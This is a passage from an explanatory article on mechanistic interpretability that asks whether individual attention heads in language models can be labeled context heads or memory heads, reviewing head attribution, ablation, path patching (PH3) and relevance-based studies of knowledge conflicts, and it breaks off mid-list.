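# Can individual attention heads be labeled as context heads or memory heads?

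## Attention heads, knowledge conflicts and what a clean label would require

Some researchers have labeled individual attention heads, which are small computing units inside a large language model, as context heads or memory heads. To predict the next token (a word or part of a word), a language model can draw on both the prompt, which is the text a user or an application supplies, and the facts that training stored in the model's weights. The two usually agree. When a prompt contradicts a stored fact, some heads, called context heads, appear to raise the score of the prompt's answer, while others, called memory heads, appear to raise the score of the memorized answer.

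A knowledge conflict is a prompt whose context answer, the one given in the prompt, differs from the memorized answer, the one the model learned in training. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used a prompt that opens with the false statement "The capital of Poland is London." and continues "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The context answer is London and the memorized answer is Warsaw. They generated 62,992 such conflicts from 248 pairs of countries and capitals. They used the terms "memory heads" and "in-context heads"; other papers call the latter "context heads".

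Labeling heads could help developers control whether a model answers from its prompt or from its training. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and pastes them into the prompt. Their developers want the model to answer from those documents even where they contradict what it learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of football's world champions. Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match needs the prompt to correct it. But if somebody plants a false statement in the prompt, the same developers may want the model to rely on its training instead. If a few heads reliably carried information from each source, developers could turn them up or down while the model runs, without retraining it. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the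 Conflict* (2024) proposes a method of this kind, which deletes the heads that favor the unwanted source. If the labels are wrong, the same adjustment could push the model away from the documents it was supposed to follow.

### How a head reads and writes

A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, represents each token position by a vector, a list of numbers with several hundred entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector at first represents only the token itself. The model then passes it through a stack of layers, each containing a set of attention heads that work in parallel and an MLP that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Pythia-1.4b, one of the models that Yu and colleagues studied, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads in all.

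Every head and MLP layer adds its output to the vector at the position where it operates. The running sum is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and later components get their input from it.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. Researchers describe their arithmetic with the verbs "read" and "write". At position $i$, a head first compares the vector there with the vector at each position up to and including $i$, and turns the comparisons into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one. It then multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a matrix, adds up the results in proportion to the weights, and adds the total to the stream at position $i$. In the notation of Ferrando,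 Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lightly simplified, the head's output is

$$\text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_i=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $X$ stacks those vectors for all positions up to $i$, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight on position $j$, and $d_h$ is the head's internal width, often 64 or 128. The softmax function converts any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. $W_{QK}$ determines which positions the head reads from, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes.

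Both matrices are fixed after training, but the attention weights and the vectors $x_j$ vary from prompt to prompt. After the first layer, they also depend on the outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers. Most of the dispute over labels is about how much of a head's behavior the matrices alone determine.

### From the residual stream to the logits

In the example, the model predicts the answer at the last position, the colon after "A". It takes the final residual stream at that position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one logit per token, a score that a last softmax turns into a probability. Since the stream is a sum and the multiplication is linear, the logits are a sum too:

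$$\text{logits}=x^{0}W_U+\sum_{\text{heads}}\text{head}\,W_U+\sum_{\text{MLP layers}}\text{mlp}\,W_U ,$$

where $x^{0}$ is the vector with which the last position began. Each head thus makes its own contribution to the score of "London" and its own contribution to the score of "Warsaw", and one can read off both by multiplying its output by the two columns of $W_U$. (The models also rescale the stream just before this step. Analysts hold the scale at its original value, which keeps the sum exact.)

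Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a head's contribution to a single logit means little by itself. Researchers commonly measure how much more the head adds to the logit for "London", the answer given in the context, than to the logit for "Warsaw", the memorized answer. A positive difference makes it a candidate context head and a negative one a candidate memory head. However, the difference is the same whether a head raises the London logit by two points or lowers the Warsaw logit by two points.

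### Why one head could serve either source

A head at the final position can support the answer "London" by copying it from the prompt. The head places most of its attention on the position of "London", and its matrix $W_{OV}$ maps the vector there to one that raises the logit of "London". Copying is common, and Elhage and colleagues counted 10 of the 12 heads in a small one-layer model without MLP layers as doing a significant amount of it.

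A head can support the answer "Warsaw" by reading from "Poland". By the later layers, the vector at that position represents more than the word itself. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) builds on earlier evidence that the early MLP layers look up facts about a subject and add them to the residual stream at the subject's last token. A later head can then pick out one of those facts and write it to the final position. Chughtai and colleagues found such a head in Pythia-2.8b (head 2 of layer 17), which extracts a country's name, currency and cities, among other things, when it reads from a subject.

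Under the formula above, a single head can do both. The sum runs over all earlier positions, and the matrix can map the vector for "London" to one output and the vector for "Poland" to another. Suppose that a head with full attention on "London" would add 2 to London's logit and nothing to Warsaw's, and with full attention on "Poland" would add 3 to Warsaw's logit and nothing to London's. If it puts 70% of its attention on "London" and 30% on "Poland" in one prompt, it adds 1.4 to London and 0.9 to Warsaw, which favors the context answer by 0.5. If the percentages are reversed in a second prompt, it adds 0.6 to London and 2.1 to Warsaw, which favors the memorized answer by 1.5. A researcher would call it a context head after seeing only the first prompt and a memory head after seeing only the second, although its matrices are the same in both.

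One can open up a real head in the same way. Each term of the sum belongs to one source position, so Ferrando and colleagues give a formula for the part of a head's logit contribution that arrives from a single token:

$$a_{nj}\,x_j W_{OV}W_U[w],$$

where $n$ is the final position and $W_U[w]$ is the column for the answer $w$. The usual net figure for a head hides this breakdown.

### Two kinds of knowledge conflict

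A conflict exists only if the model has stored a competing fact. Fouilhé and colleagues checked this on 31 models by asking them for facts with no contradiction in the prompt. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors in the test, so when they repeat a false author from the prompt, they have no stored answer for it to override. World capitals are a better test case because models with 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85% of them.

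Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, distinguish two ways of creating the contradiction. A substitution conflict is a single sentence with the answer swapped, such as "The capital of Poland is London." A coherent conflict places the false answer in a fluent passage that elaborates on and supports it. For the Polish example, it might read: "The capital of Poland is London. The Polish parliament sits in London, a short walk from the president's residence, and schoolchildren from Gdańsk to Kraków visit the city to learn how their country governs itself. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Passages in the dataset they built are about 120 tokens long, and one presents Beijing as the cultural heart of France.

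The difference matters a great deal to what models answer. Li and colleagues measured how often three models named the correct capital:

| Model | No conflict | Substitution conflict | Coherent conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 94.1% | 15.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 95.1% | 22.3% | 0.0% |
| Phi-2 | 93.0% | 61.6% | 0.0% |

Fouilhé and colleagues found that, across six kinds of fact, the coherent passage raised the share of context answers in all 31 models they tested. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

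Persuasive content may be only part of the reason, because a coherent passage also repeats the false answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the one-sentence falsehood twice, Pythia models of every size gave the context answer in 85% to 97% of cases. Each repetition gives a head at the final position another place to copy from, and the extra sentences change the vectors at later positions before the head reads them. The same head therefore receives different inputs in the two conflict types, even though the question is the same.

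### Direct effects, total effects and ablation

To find out what a head does, researchers change its output and observe the effect. Here, ablation means any replacement of a component's output. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word only for outright removal and calls replacement "activation patching". Let $c(x)$ be the component's normal output on prompt $x$, and $\tilde h$ the vector that replaces it. Three choices of $\tilde h$ are common.

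- Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros: $\tilde h=0$.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of other prompts $x'$: $\tilde h=\mathbb{E}_{x'}[c(x')]$.
- Resample ablation substitutes its output on one other prompt: $\tilde h=c(x')$.

Ferrando and colleagues warn that zero ablation can take the model outside its natural range of activations, and a change in the answer may then reflect general damage. Resample ablation avoids the zero vector, but its result depends on the other prompt, $x'$. If $x'$ replaces "London" with "Madrid" and keeps Poland, the swap removes what the head carried about London and leaves what it carried about Poland's real capital. If $x'$ asks about Chile and keeps London, the swap does the reverse. A head that carries both kinds of information would show a different effect in each case.

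Whatever the replacement, there are two ways to measure its consequences, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give formal definitions of both. Let $Y(x)$ be the quantity of interest, for instance the logit of "London", and let "do" mark a value that the experimenter sets by hand. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to $Y$ while every other component, written $M$, keeps the output $m(x)$ that it had in the unaltered run:

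$$\text{direct effect}=Y(x)-Y\big(x\mid \text{do}(c=\tilde h,\;M=m(x))\big).$$

The total effect lets all later components respond to the change:

$$\text{total effect}=Y(x)-Y\big(x\mid \text{do}(c=\tilde h)\big).$$

With this order of subtraction, a positive number means that the component supports the answer. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. Under zero ablation, the direct effect is the head's contribution to the logit in the earlier sum, so a single run of the model is enough to compute it for every head. Total effects require a new run for each head.

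A head's direct and total effects can differ widely. A head that operates at the position of "Poland" has no direct effect on the answer, because its output reaches the final position only through later heads, but its total effect may be large if those heads depend on it. The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect. Suppose a head adds 2 points to London's logit, and when it is removed, a later head adds 1.5 points more than before. The direct effect is 2 and the total effect is 0.5. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Evidence for a label based on one kind of effect is therefore not automatically evidence for a label based on the other.

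### Four tests for a clean label

Yu and colleagues note in a footnote that the memory head they found may have other functions and that other heads may share its role. According to Li and colleagues, earlier work made a stronger assumption, that such heads promote either memory or context exclusively. A head would have to pass four tests for "context head" to name a property of the head and not just the outcome of one measurement.

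To earn a clean label, a head would have to promote one source only. For a context head, this means that what it reads from "London" raises London, and what it reads from "Poland" does not raise Warsaw by any comparable amount. A positive London-minus-Warsaw difference is not enough, because the head with the invented figures above would have one on the first prompt. Attention weights are not enough either. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *Competition of Mechanisms* that highly active heads attend to the position of the context answer whichever answer they promote.

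A head would also have to keep its role when the prompt changes from a substitution conflict to a coherent one, from one phrasing of the question to another, or from capitals to, say, athletes and their sports. The direction of its effect would have to stay the same, but the strength could vary. The model's final answer could vary too, because a context head can keep pushing the output towards London while memory heads outweigh it. This condition is demanding because both the attention weights and the vectors they select depend on the prompt.

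Ablating a context head should also make London less likely relative to Warsaw in the model's output, and ablating a memory head should do the opposite. This tests the head's total effect, so a head with a large direct effect can fail. The comparison with the rival answer is necessary because ablation may make the model worse at producing any city, in which case a drop in London's probability alone would be weak evidence about the head's function. The result would be more convincing if zero, mean and resample ablation agreed.

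Finally, the same procedure should find heads with the same role in other models. The head numbers need not match, because they don't correspond across models. A high rank is not enough, since any procedure that ranks heads will put some head at the top. The head it selects in the new model must also promote one source, keep its role on new prompts and have the predicted effect when removed. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* claims that its method carries over to other models, relations and prompt formats. A label that met every other requirement but did not carry over to other models could still correctly describe a head in one model and be useful to whoever runs that model, but it would not name a general kind of transformer component.

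## Studies that labeled heads by attribution and patching

Two studies provide the main evidence for labeling individual heads. Both found heads that promote either the answer in the context or the answer the model memorized. Altering those heads changed the model's answers in the direction expected from the labels. Yu and colleagues altered one head at a time. Jin, Cao and colleagues, in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, removed a few percent of all heads at once in eight models.

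### Head attribution in Pythia-1.4b

Yu and colleagues began with the model's behavior. They counted how often each country and capital appears in the Pile, the text collection on which the Pythia models trained. Pythia-1.4b gave the memorized answer more often for countries that the Pile mentions often, and larger models gave it more often overall. They then looked for heads that could account for the choice, using a method called head attribution. It computes each head's direct effect on the gap between the two answers. For the Polish prompt, it works like this:

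1. Run the model on the prompt and record what each of the 384 heads produces at the last position.
2. Convert each head's output into a vector in the residual stream. An attention layer normally joins its 16 head outputs end to end and multiplies them by a single output matrix. Cutting that matrix into 16 blocks and multiplying each head by its own block gives the same total, so every head has a separate vector.
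3. Multiply that vector by the unembedding columns for "London" and "Warsaw" and take the London-minus-Warsaw difference, as described earlier.

In symbols, the score of head $h$ is

$$\Delta_h=\text{head}_h\,\big(W_U[\text{London}]-W_U[\text{Warsaw}]\big).$$

Positive scores favor the context answer and negative ones the memorized answer.

To find heads that promoted the same type of answer across many prompts, they sorted the prompts into ten groups by frequency and drew 20 from each, for a total of 200. In each set of 20, the model had answered ten prompts with the context city and ten with the memorized one. Scores varied from batch to batch, but some heads consistently promoted one type of answer. On 20 randomly chosen prompts, the scores of individual heads ranged from +4 (towards the context answer) to −10 (towards the memorized answer).

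Attribution produced only a shortlist, and they next scaled each candidate up and down on the same 200 examples and kept the head that changed the most answers in the intended direction. For Pythia-1.4b, they chose head 7 of layer 15 (written 15.7) as the memory head. They give full results only for heads that passed both steps, so the results don't show how often a head with a strong attribution score has little effect when scaled.

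### Scaling a single head

The intervention multiplies the head's value vectors, and therefore its output, by a number $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=1$ changes nothing, and setting $\alpha=0$ is zero ablation. The best setting for head 15.7 was $\alpha=-0.7$, which reverses the head's usual output and scales it to 70% of its strength.

When Yu and colleagues applied this setting to all 62,992 prompts, the share of context answers rose from 26% to 86.2% and the share of memorized answers fell from 43% to 4%. The model also stopped favoring the memorized answer for frequently mentioned countries. Yu and colleagues found a memory head in each of the two other models they examined, Pythia-2.8b and GPT-2 XL.

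Scaling a head by a negative $\alpha$ does more than remove it. If a head normally puts Warsaw 2 points ahead of London, zeroing it moves the gap by 2 points, and scaling it by −0.7 moves the gap by 3.4, before later components respond. Those figures therefore show that scaling the head can strongly affect the model's answer, but they don't measure how much the model depends on the head to recall capitals.

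The intervention also changed the form of the answers. The number beginning with "The capital of", the country's name and "is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, or 91% of the total, and 92% of those went on to name the context city. When one prompt stated that the capital of Antigua and Barbuda is Tirana, the model originally replied that Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda. With the head reversed, it repeated the prompt's false sentence. Yu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that turning the head down makes the model pay more attention to the prompt and copy from it. If they are right, part of the effect came from a change in how the model begins its answer. Attribution measured only the competition between "London" and "Warsaw" as the next word.

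Some of the new context answers replaced failed answers rather than memorized ones. Before the intervention, 31% of answers named neither city, and most of these just repeated the country's name. Afterwards, about 10% named neither. Of the 60-point rise in context answers, 39 points therefore came from memorized answers and 21 from failed ones.

Effects in the reverse direction were much weaker, so the two heads did not act as equal opposites. Scaling the memory head up raised memorized answers only from 43% to 50%, and scaling the context head down worked no better. Scaling the context head up raised context answers by 12 points and lowered memorized answers by about 20, but it helped little when the false capital was a city that the Pile mentions often. Yu and colleagues point out that earlier research located stored facts in the MLP layers, so adjusting attention alone may not be enough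 to recover them.

All these figures come from one wording of the question. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the behavioral experiments, though not the head scaling, on 31 models, using five wordings that each followed the same false statement. In the Pythia family, the choice of wording alone changed the share of memorized answers by 23 points in the smallest model they tested and by 90 in the largest. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital in the question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. Changing a few words can therefore shift the answers by more than the main effect of 39 points, and a head's measured influence in one format may be a poor guide to its influence in another.

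### A geographic head

Yu and colleagues examined the weights of head 15.7 to learn what it writes. They applied singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions ordered by strength, to the matrix $W_{OV}$. They then multiplied each output direction by the unembedding matrix and listed the ten tokens with the highest scores.

Many of the lists were about places. One contained "Italian", "Italy", "Naples" and "pasta", another "Greece" and "Athens", and a third "Philippines" and "Manila". A context head they analyzed for comparison had no such clusters. They concluded that the memory head handles geographic information and does not represent a general preference for true statements.

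This supports a narrower label than "memory head". But a head with a geographic vocabulary might well raise both London and Warsaw, since both are places. The vocabulary also does not by itself explain why the intervention worked. On a different sample of prompts, the same procedure selected head 11 of layer 11, which had a similar effect when scaled but no readable vocabulary.

Yu and colleagues also tested their method on CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains, including companies, names and dates. One prompt states that Google developed the Apple A5 chip and then asks the model to complete "Apple A5 is created by". They kept the heads and scaling factors that they had chosen on capitals. Reversing the memory head, 15.7, should have made context answers more common, but both context answers and memorized answers became less common, and the model gave more answers that were neither.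 Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to the head's specialization in geography. Head 15.7 therefore fails the requirement that a head keep the same role when the subject changes, or at least its label has to include the subject.

### From information routes to opposing heads

Jin and colleagues used a different method to assign the same two labels. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly without the false statement, so every prompt contained a real conflict. They then narrowed the search for heads in stages in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 heads, and repeated the analysis in GPT-J.

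They first zeroed the outputs of several neighboring layers at a time. At the last position, the attention layers in the middle and later part of the model mattered most. They then blocked the last position from attending to particular words. When the model was answering from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the memorized answer more probable, while blocking attention to the country's name in the false statement made it less probable. The last position therefore receives the context answer from the false capital and the memorized answer from the country's name.

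This is good evidence for two routes of information but weaker evidence for two kinds of head, because the experiment blocked a word for all heads in a group of layers at once. A single head can read from both words, as in the earlier example of London and Poland.

In a further experiment, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a true statement followed by a false one, and the model output the true answer 97.6% of the time. It copied the answer from the true statement and no longer extracted it from the country's name. A head that promotes "Warsaw" in such a prompt is therefore promoting the memorized answer, but it does so by copying from the context.

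To identify individual heads, they computed a gradient score. Let $\mathcal{L}(y\mid x)$ be the model's loss for answer $y$ on prompt $x$, a number that is high when the model considers the answer improbable. The importance of head $h$ on a set of examples $D$ is

$$I_h(D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left|\,h^{\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(y\mid x)}{\partial h}\,\right|,$$

where $h$ also stands for the head's output vector. The quantity between the bars estimates how much the loss would change if the output shrank to zero. For the memory score, they took prompts that the model had answered from memory, computed the importance with the memorized answer as $y$, and subtracted the importance with the context answer as $y$. The context score reverses the roles of the two answers and uses prompts that the model had answered from the context.

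In the resulting maps, some heads in the middle and later layers appeared to play opposite roles. Jin and colleagues named them memory heads and context heads and proposed that they "may serve in a mutually exclusive capacity during knowledge conflicts". As a check, they took the top 5% of heads on each score (60 heads in GPT-2 XL) and a random 5% for comparison. They multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix and recorded how often the top token was the memorized answer or the context answer. Memory heads and context heads differed clearly in which answer they extracted.

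The two groups differ, but the evidence doesn't establish that they are mutually exclusive. The absolute value in the formula discards the sign, so a head that makes the memorized answer much more likely can score the same as one that makes it much less likely. The two scores come from different prompts, and the procedure allows a head to rank high on both. The vocabulary check compares groups, and a group can favor one answer on average even if many of its heads contribute to both. Li and colleagues later tested the claim of mutual exclusivity directly and reported heads whose role reverses between types of conflict.

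### PH3: path patching, then pruning

Jin and colleagues saw another problem with the gradient score, which is that it can mix one head's influence with that of others. Their intervention method, PH3 (for "Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing"), therefore ranks heads by path patching, which replaces one component's output with its output on another prompt while holding chosen other components fixed. To compute a head's context score, PH3 does the following:

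1. Run the original prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Replace the false capital in the prompt with a placeholder token that stands for an unknown word, run the model again, and record the outputs.
3. Run the original prompt once more with every head held at its original output, except for the head under study, which gets its output from the second run.

The score compares the gap between the two answers in the original run with the gap in the patched run:

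$$S_c=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(P(a_c)-P(a_m)\big)_{\text{original}}-\big(P(a_c)-P(a_m)\big)_{\text{patched}}\Big].$$

Here $a_c$ is the context answer and $a_m$ is the memorized one. A positive score means the head's normal output favors the context answer over the memorized one. The memory score $S_m$ follows the same steps with the gap reversed. Its second prompt keeps the false capital but replaces the country with the placeholder.

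PH3 then removes the heads with the most negative scores by setting them to zero. It uses context scores to make a model follow its prompt and memory scores to make a model rely on its training. Jin and colleagues tried removing 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 15% of heads on 200 development examples and found that 5% usually worked very well. That is 60 heads in GPT-2 XL, whereas Yu and colleagues scaled a single head.

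As with resample ablation, the second prompt determines what PH3 can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching misses components unaffected by the change between the two prompts. Both prompts used to compute the context score contain "Poland", so a head that retrieves Warsaw from "Poland" should write nearly the same thing in both runs and score close to zero, unless the missing city changes where it reads from. The lowest scores should go to heads that respond to the word "London" by making the model less likely to output it. Removing those heads would make a model follow its prompt more, but it would not show that they had supplied the memorized fact.

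Scoring in probabilities has its own drawback. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared probability with the logit difference and found that probability can miss components that work against the correct answer. In one test on GPT-2 small, with prompts that differed by a single name, probability identified one of two known heads of this type and the logit difference identified both. The same could happen in PH3, which has to find exactly such opposing heads. Suppose that London has a probability of 0.97 and Warsaw 0.01. The gap is already 0.96, so removing a head that opposes London can widen it by at most 0.04, however strongly the head was pushing. (Jin and colleagues describe the third step as measuring a change in logits, but their formula uses probabilities.)

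### How well the pruning worked

On world capitals, PH3 could make models rely much more on either memory or the prompt. Across eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, it raised the average share of memorized answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. When Jin and colleagues used it to favor the prompt, the average share of context answers rose from 50.3% to 88.8%. After pruning, that share ranged from 68.9% in GPT-2 XL to 99.3% in GPT-J.

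Success in both directions improves on the single-head results, where restoring the memorized answer had been difficult. Instructions in the prompt did not have the same effect. When Jin and colleagues told GPT-2 XL to ignore the context and answer from its internal memory, the share of memorized answers fell from 59.2% to 12.5%.

The results varied considerably with the ranking method. Pruning by the gradient score raised GPT-2 XL's memorized answers to 72.4%, compared with 97.9% for path patching. In Pythia-12B, pruning by the gradient score was meant to increase context answers but cut them from 40.3% to 19.6%. The proposal that context heads and memory heads are mutually exclusive is also based on the gradient score.

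To test transfer, Jin and colleagues scored heads on capitals only and then removed the same heads while asking about official languages, the country where a city lies, and the continent where a country lies. Averaging their results over the eight models gives these figures:

| Question | Memorized answers, before | Memorized answers, pruned to favor memory | Context answers, before | Context answers, pruned to favor context |
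|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 50% | 94% | 50% | 89% |
| Official language | 27% | 71% | 73% | 87% |
| Country | 37% | 55% | 62% | 88% |
| Continent | 28% | 55% | 72% | 79% |

Every average moved in the intended direction, and Jin and colleagues concluded that the method finds universal memory and context heads. The results for single models are less consistent. In Pythia-6.9B, pruning to favor memory raised memorized answers about a city's country only from 41.3% to 41.8%. In OPT-1.3B, pruning to favor context lowered context answers about continents from 80.8% to 44.1%, and more than half of all answers then matched neither the context nor memory. Pruning that only shifted the balance between the two sources would not have this effect, which suggests that some of the removed heads had been helping the model produce a suitable answer at all.

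All four relations are also geographic, so PH3's transfer does not conflict with the failure of head 15.7 on CounterFact, whose facts come from many fields. Heads that handle places could help with capitals, languages and continents without having a general role in choosing between prompt and memory.

Jin and colleagues did one test outside geography, with 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They gave three models five retrieved passages per question, at least one of them relevant, and measured recall, which credits a model for giving the correct answer. Pruning heads raised average recall by 4.8 points, an instruction to use the context raised it by 2.4, and the two together raised it by 6.2. Removing 3% of heads worked better than removing 5%, so heads that appear to keep a model from using the context when it conflicts with the model's memory of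 a capital may be useful for ordinary reading.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may have other functions, such as tracking relationships across a long text, and that they had not explored how pruning affects a model's other abilities. Their prompts were also simple and contained no irrelevant material. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a study of how unrelated statements in a prompt distract models, adds that the method examines each head without considering interactions between heads. This is a limitation because the method then removes dozens of heads together. Li and colleagues later retested PH3 on other kinds of conflict.

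### What a difference score leaves out

Head attribution and PH3 use different formulas, but both score a head by comparing its effects on two answers. The score predicts which answer gains when the head changes, but does not determine what the head contributes to each answer.

Consider three invented heads. Each figure is the head's contribution to a logit, measured against its average contribution to all other tokens.

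| Invented head | Added to Warsaw | Added to London | London minus Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | +3.0 | +2.5 | −0.5 |

All three heads score −0.5, so each would be labeled a memory head under attribution, but only head A fits that label. Head B suppresses the context answer and contributes nothing to the memorized one. Head C strongly promotes both answers, and 2.5 of the 3.0 points it gives Warsaw cancel out in the score.

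Head C's label could also easily change. If a different wording raised its London contribution from 2.5 to 3.2 and left Warsaw at 3.0, its score would become +0.2 and it would count as a context head, even though its support for both cities would have hardly changed.

Subtracting one answer's logit from the other's helps a researcher who wants to know why the model output London rather than Warsaw, because it sets aside the many components that make every city more likely when the question asks for a city. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that a logit difference does not register a component that affects both answers equally. This becomes a problem when researchers use the score, which was designed to explain why one answer won, to describe a head's function.

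Changing the model's output does not fully solve the problem either. If a researcher zeroed head C, London would gain half a point on Warsaw, as the label "memory head" predicts, but both cities would fall relative to every other token. Scaling the head by −0.7 would have a larger effect of the same kind, turning +3.0 for Warsaw and +2.5 for London into −2.1 and −1.75. London would gain 0.85 points on Warsaw, but Warsaw would lose 5.1 points and London 4.25 relative to the rest of the vocabulary. If another word had been close behind, the model would now output that word.

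On CounterFact, reversing the memory head made both kinds of answer rarer, as expected from a head like C. Other explanations are possible, including general damage from giving later layers an unnatural input. On capitals, answers that named neither city became less common, so the pattern does not hold everywhere. Separate figures for the head's effect on each answer would help to decide between these explanations, but they cannot be calculated from a published difference between the two effects.

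Heads like head B exist in real models. Ortu and colleagues studied GPT-2 small with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the memorized answer is Apple. Two heads in the last two layers accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in favor of the memorized answer, so a difference score would rank them as the model's leading memory heads. Both read mainly from the context answer and lower its logit. Neither adds more to the memorized answer's logit than an average head in its layer does. When Ortu and colleagues removed the two heads together, memorized answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. Removing memory heads should have this effect, but neither head supplied the memorized answer.

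## Close examination of what single heads read and write

Ortu and colleagues recognized the two suppressing heads in GPT-2 small by checking which word each head read and which logits it changed. Other researchers have since examined heads in more detail. Some found groups of heads with distinct roles, and others found that one head can have several roles.

### Separating context heads from memory heads by relevance

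*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest recent case for specialization. It studies instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using questions from NQ-Swap, a dataset whose passages contain false answers. One passage credits "Knockin' on Heaven's Door" to Jacques Cousteau instead of Bob Dylan. The models answered questions either with such a passage (open-book) or without one (closed-book).

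The head scores come from AttnLRP, a method that starts from one answer's logit and works backwards through the network, dividing the logit among the components that produced it. A component's share is called its relevance. Each calculation explains only one answer's logit, so a head gets no relevance for lowering the rival answer's logit. The method also traces influence through later components, so it can detect heads that operate before the last position.

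Let $R_h(y)$ be the total positive relevance of head $h$ for answer $y$. The score compares the two settings:

$$D_h=\mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\big[R_h(y_{\text{context}})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}\big[R_h(y_{\text{memorized}})\big].$$

Kahardipraja and colleagues labeled the 100 highest-scoring heads as context heads and the 100 lowest-scoring heads as memory heads (in their terms, "in-context" and "parametric" heads). The two sets cannot overlap because they come from opposite ends of one list, which has 1,024 heads in Llama and Mistral and 672 in Gemma.

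The score also fails to identify heads that serve both sources. Suppose one head has a relevance of 9 with the passage and 6 without it, while another has 3 and 0. Both score +3, although only the second is inactive when the model answers from memory. A head that matters equally in both settings scores zero, which ranks it in the middle of the list with heads that do nothing in either. Kahardipraja and colleagues acknowledge that some heads in the middle are not exclusively specialized.

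### Removing the heads and transplanting their outputs

The interventions give better evidence than the ranking. In Llama, zeroing 20 context heads in the open-book setting, or 20 memory heads in the closed-book setting, reduced performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the test. Zeroing 100 reduced it by 44% to 69%, while zeroing random heads had little effect. Heads chosen on NQ-Swap also mattered for TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions.

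However, the two groups were not independent. Removing memory heads had little effect on open-book answers, but removing context heads noticeably harmed closed-book answers, where there was no passage to read. This is probably because some context heads read the question, which a model must do whether the answer comes from the passage or from memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues therefore distinguish task heads, which read the question, from retrieval heads, which read the answer in the passage.

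This helps to explain an uneven result in their test of knowledge conflicts. They removed context heads from models that had a false passage in the prompt and measured recall of the true answer:

| Context heads removed | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 12.0% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 27.7% |
| 40 | 24.3% | 37.3% | 23.5% |
| 60 | 35.1% | 37.6% | 20.3% |
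| 80 | 33.1% | 45.0% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 16.9% | 45.9% | 9.2% |

With no passage, the three models had recall of 52%, 46% and 45%. Removing 100 heads thus brought Mistral almost back to its closed-book level, but left Gemma worse than before the intervention. In some failures, the model gave neither answer. Without its context heads, for example, Llama stopped naming Cousteau as the songwriter, but instead of naming Dylan it gave a vague reply about "the composer". Removing memory heads had smaller effects. Recall of the false answer rose from 69% to 76% in Llama, from 67% to 74% in Gemma, and from 68% to 75% in Mistral before falling there to 62%.

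Kahardipraja and colleagues also moved the heads' outputs between prompts. They saved the outputs of 40 task heads from a biography followed by a question, amplified them two- or threefold, and inserted them into another biography that had no question. The models answered the missing question with a recall of 88% to 95%, compared with 8% to 18% for random heads. They also took memory heads' outputs from unfinished statements such as "John Backus was born in" and inserted them into questions about someone else. When asked for the occupation of the actress Helena Bonham Carter, Llama replied "computer scientist", Backus's occupation. Recall of details about the person in the original statement was 35% to 44%, compared with 7% to 13% for random heads.

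These transplants show that each group can carry the kind of information its label suggests, but not that every head in the group does so, or does only that. In Gemma, some task heads scored on the memory side of the ranking. When the researchers used only task heads that were also strong context heads, Gemma's recall on questions about birth dates fell from 99% to 22%.

Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that memory heads may also specialize in different kinds of fact. Using 100 of them instead of 50 raised Llama's recall of transplanted birth dates from 13% to 37%, but hardly changed its recall of where people had studied. Such specialization would fit the geographic head that Yu and colleagues found.

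### Three claims about mixing

Researchers who say that heads mix several jobs can mean three different things:

- **A head does different jobs on different prompts.** It might copy "London" from one prompt and retrieve "Warsaw" on another. A label could then be correct for one type of prompt only.
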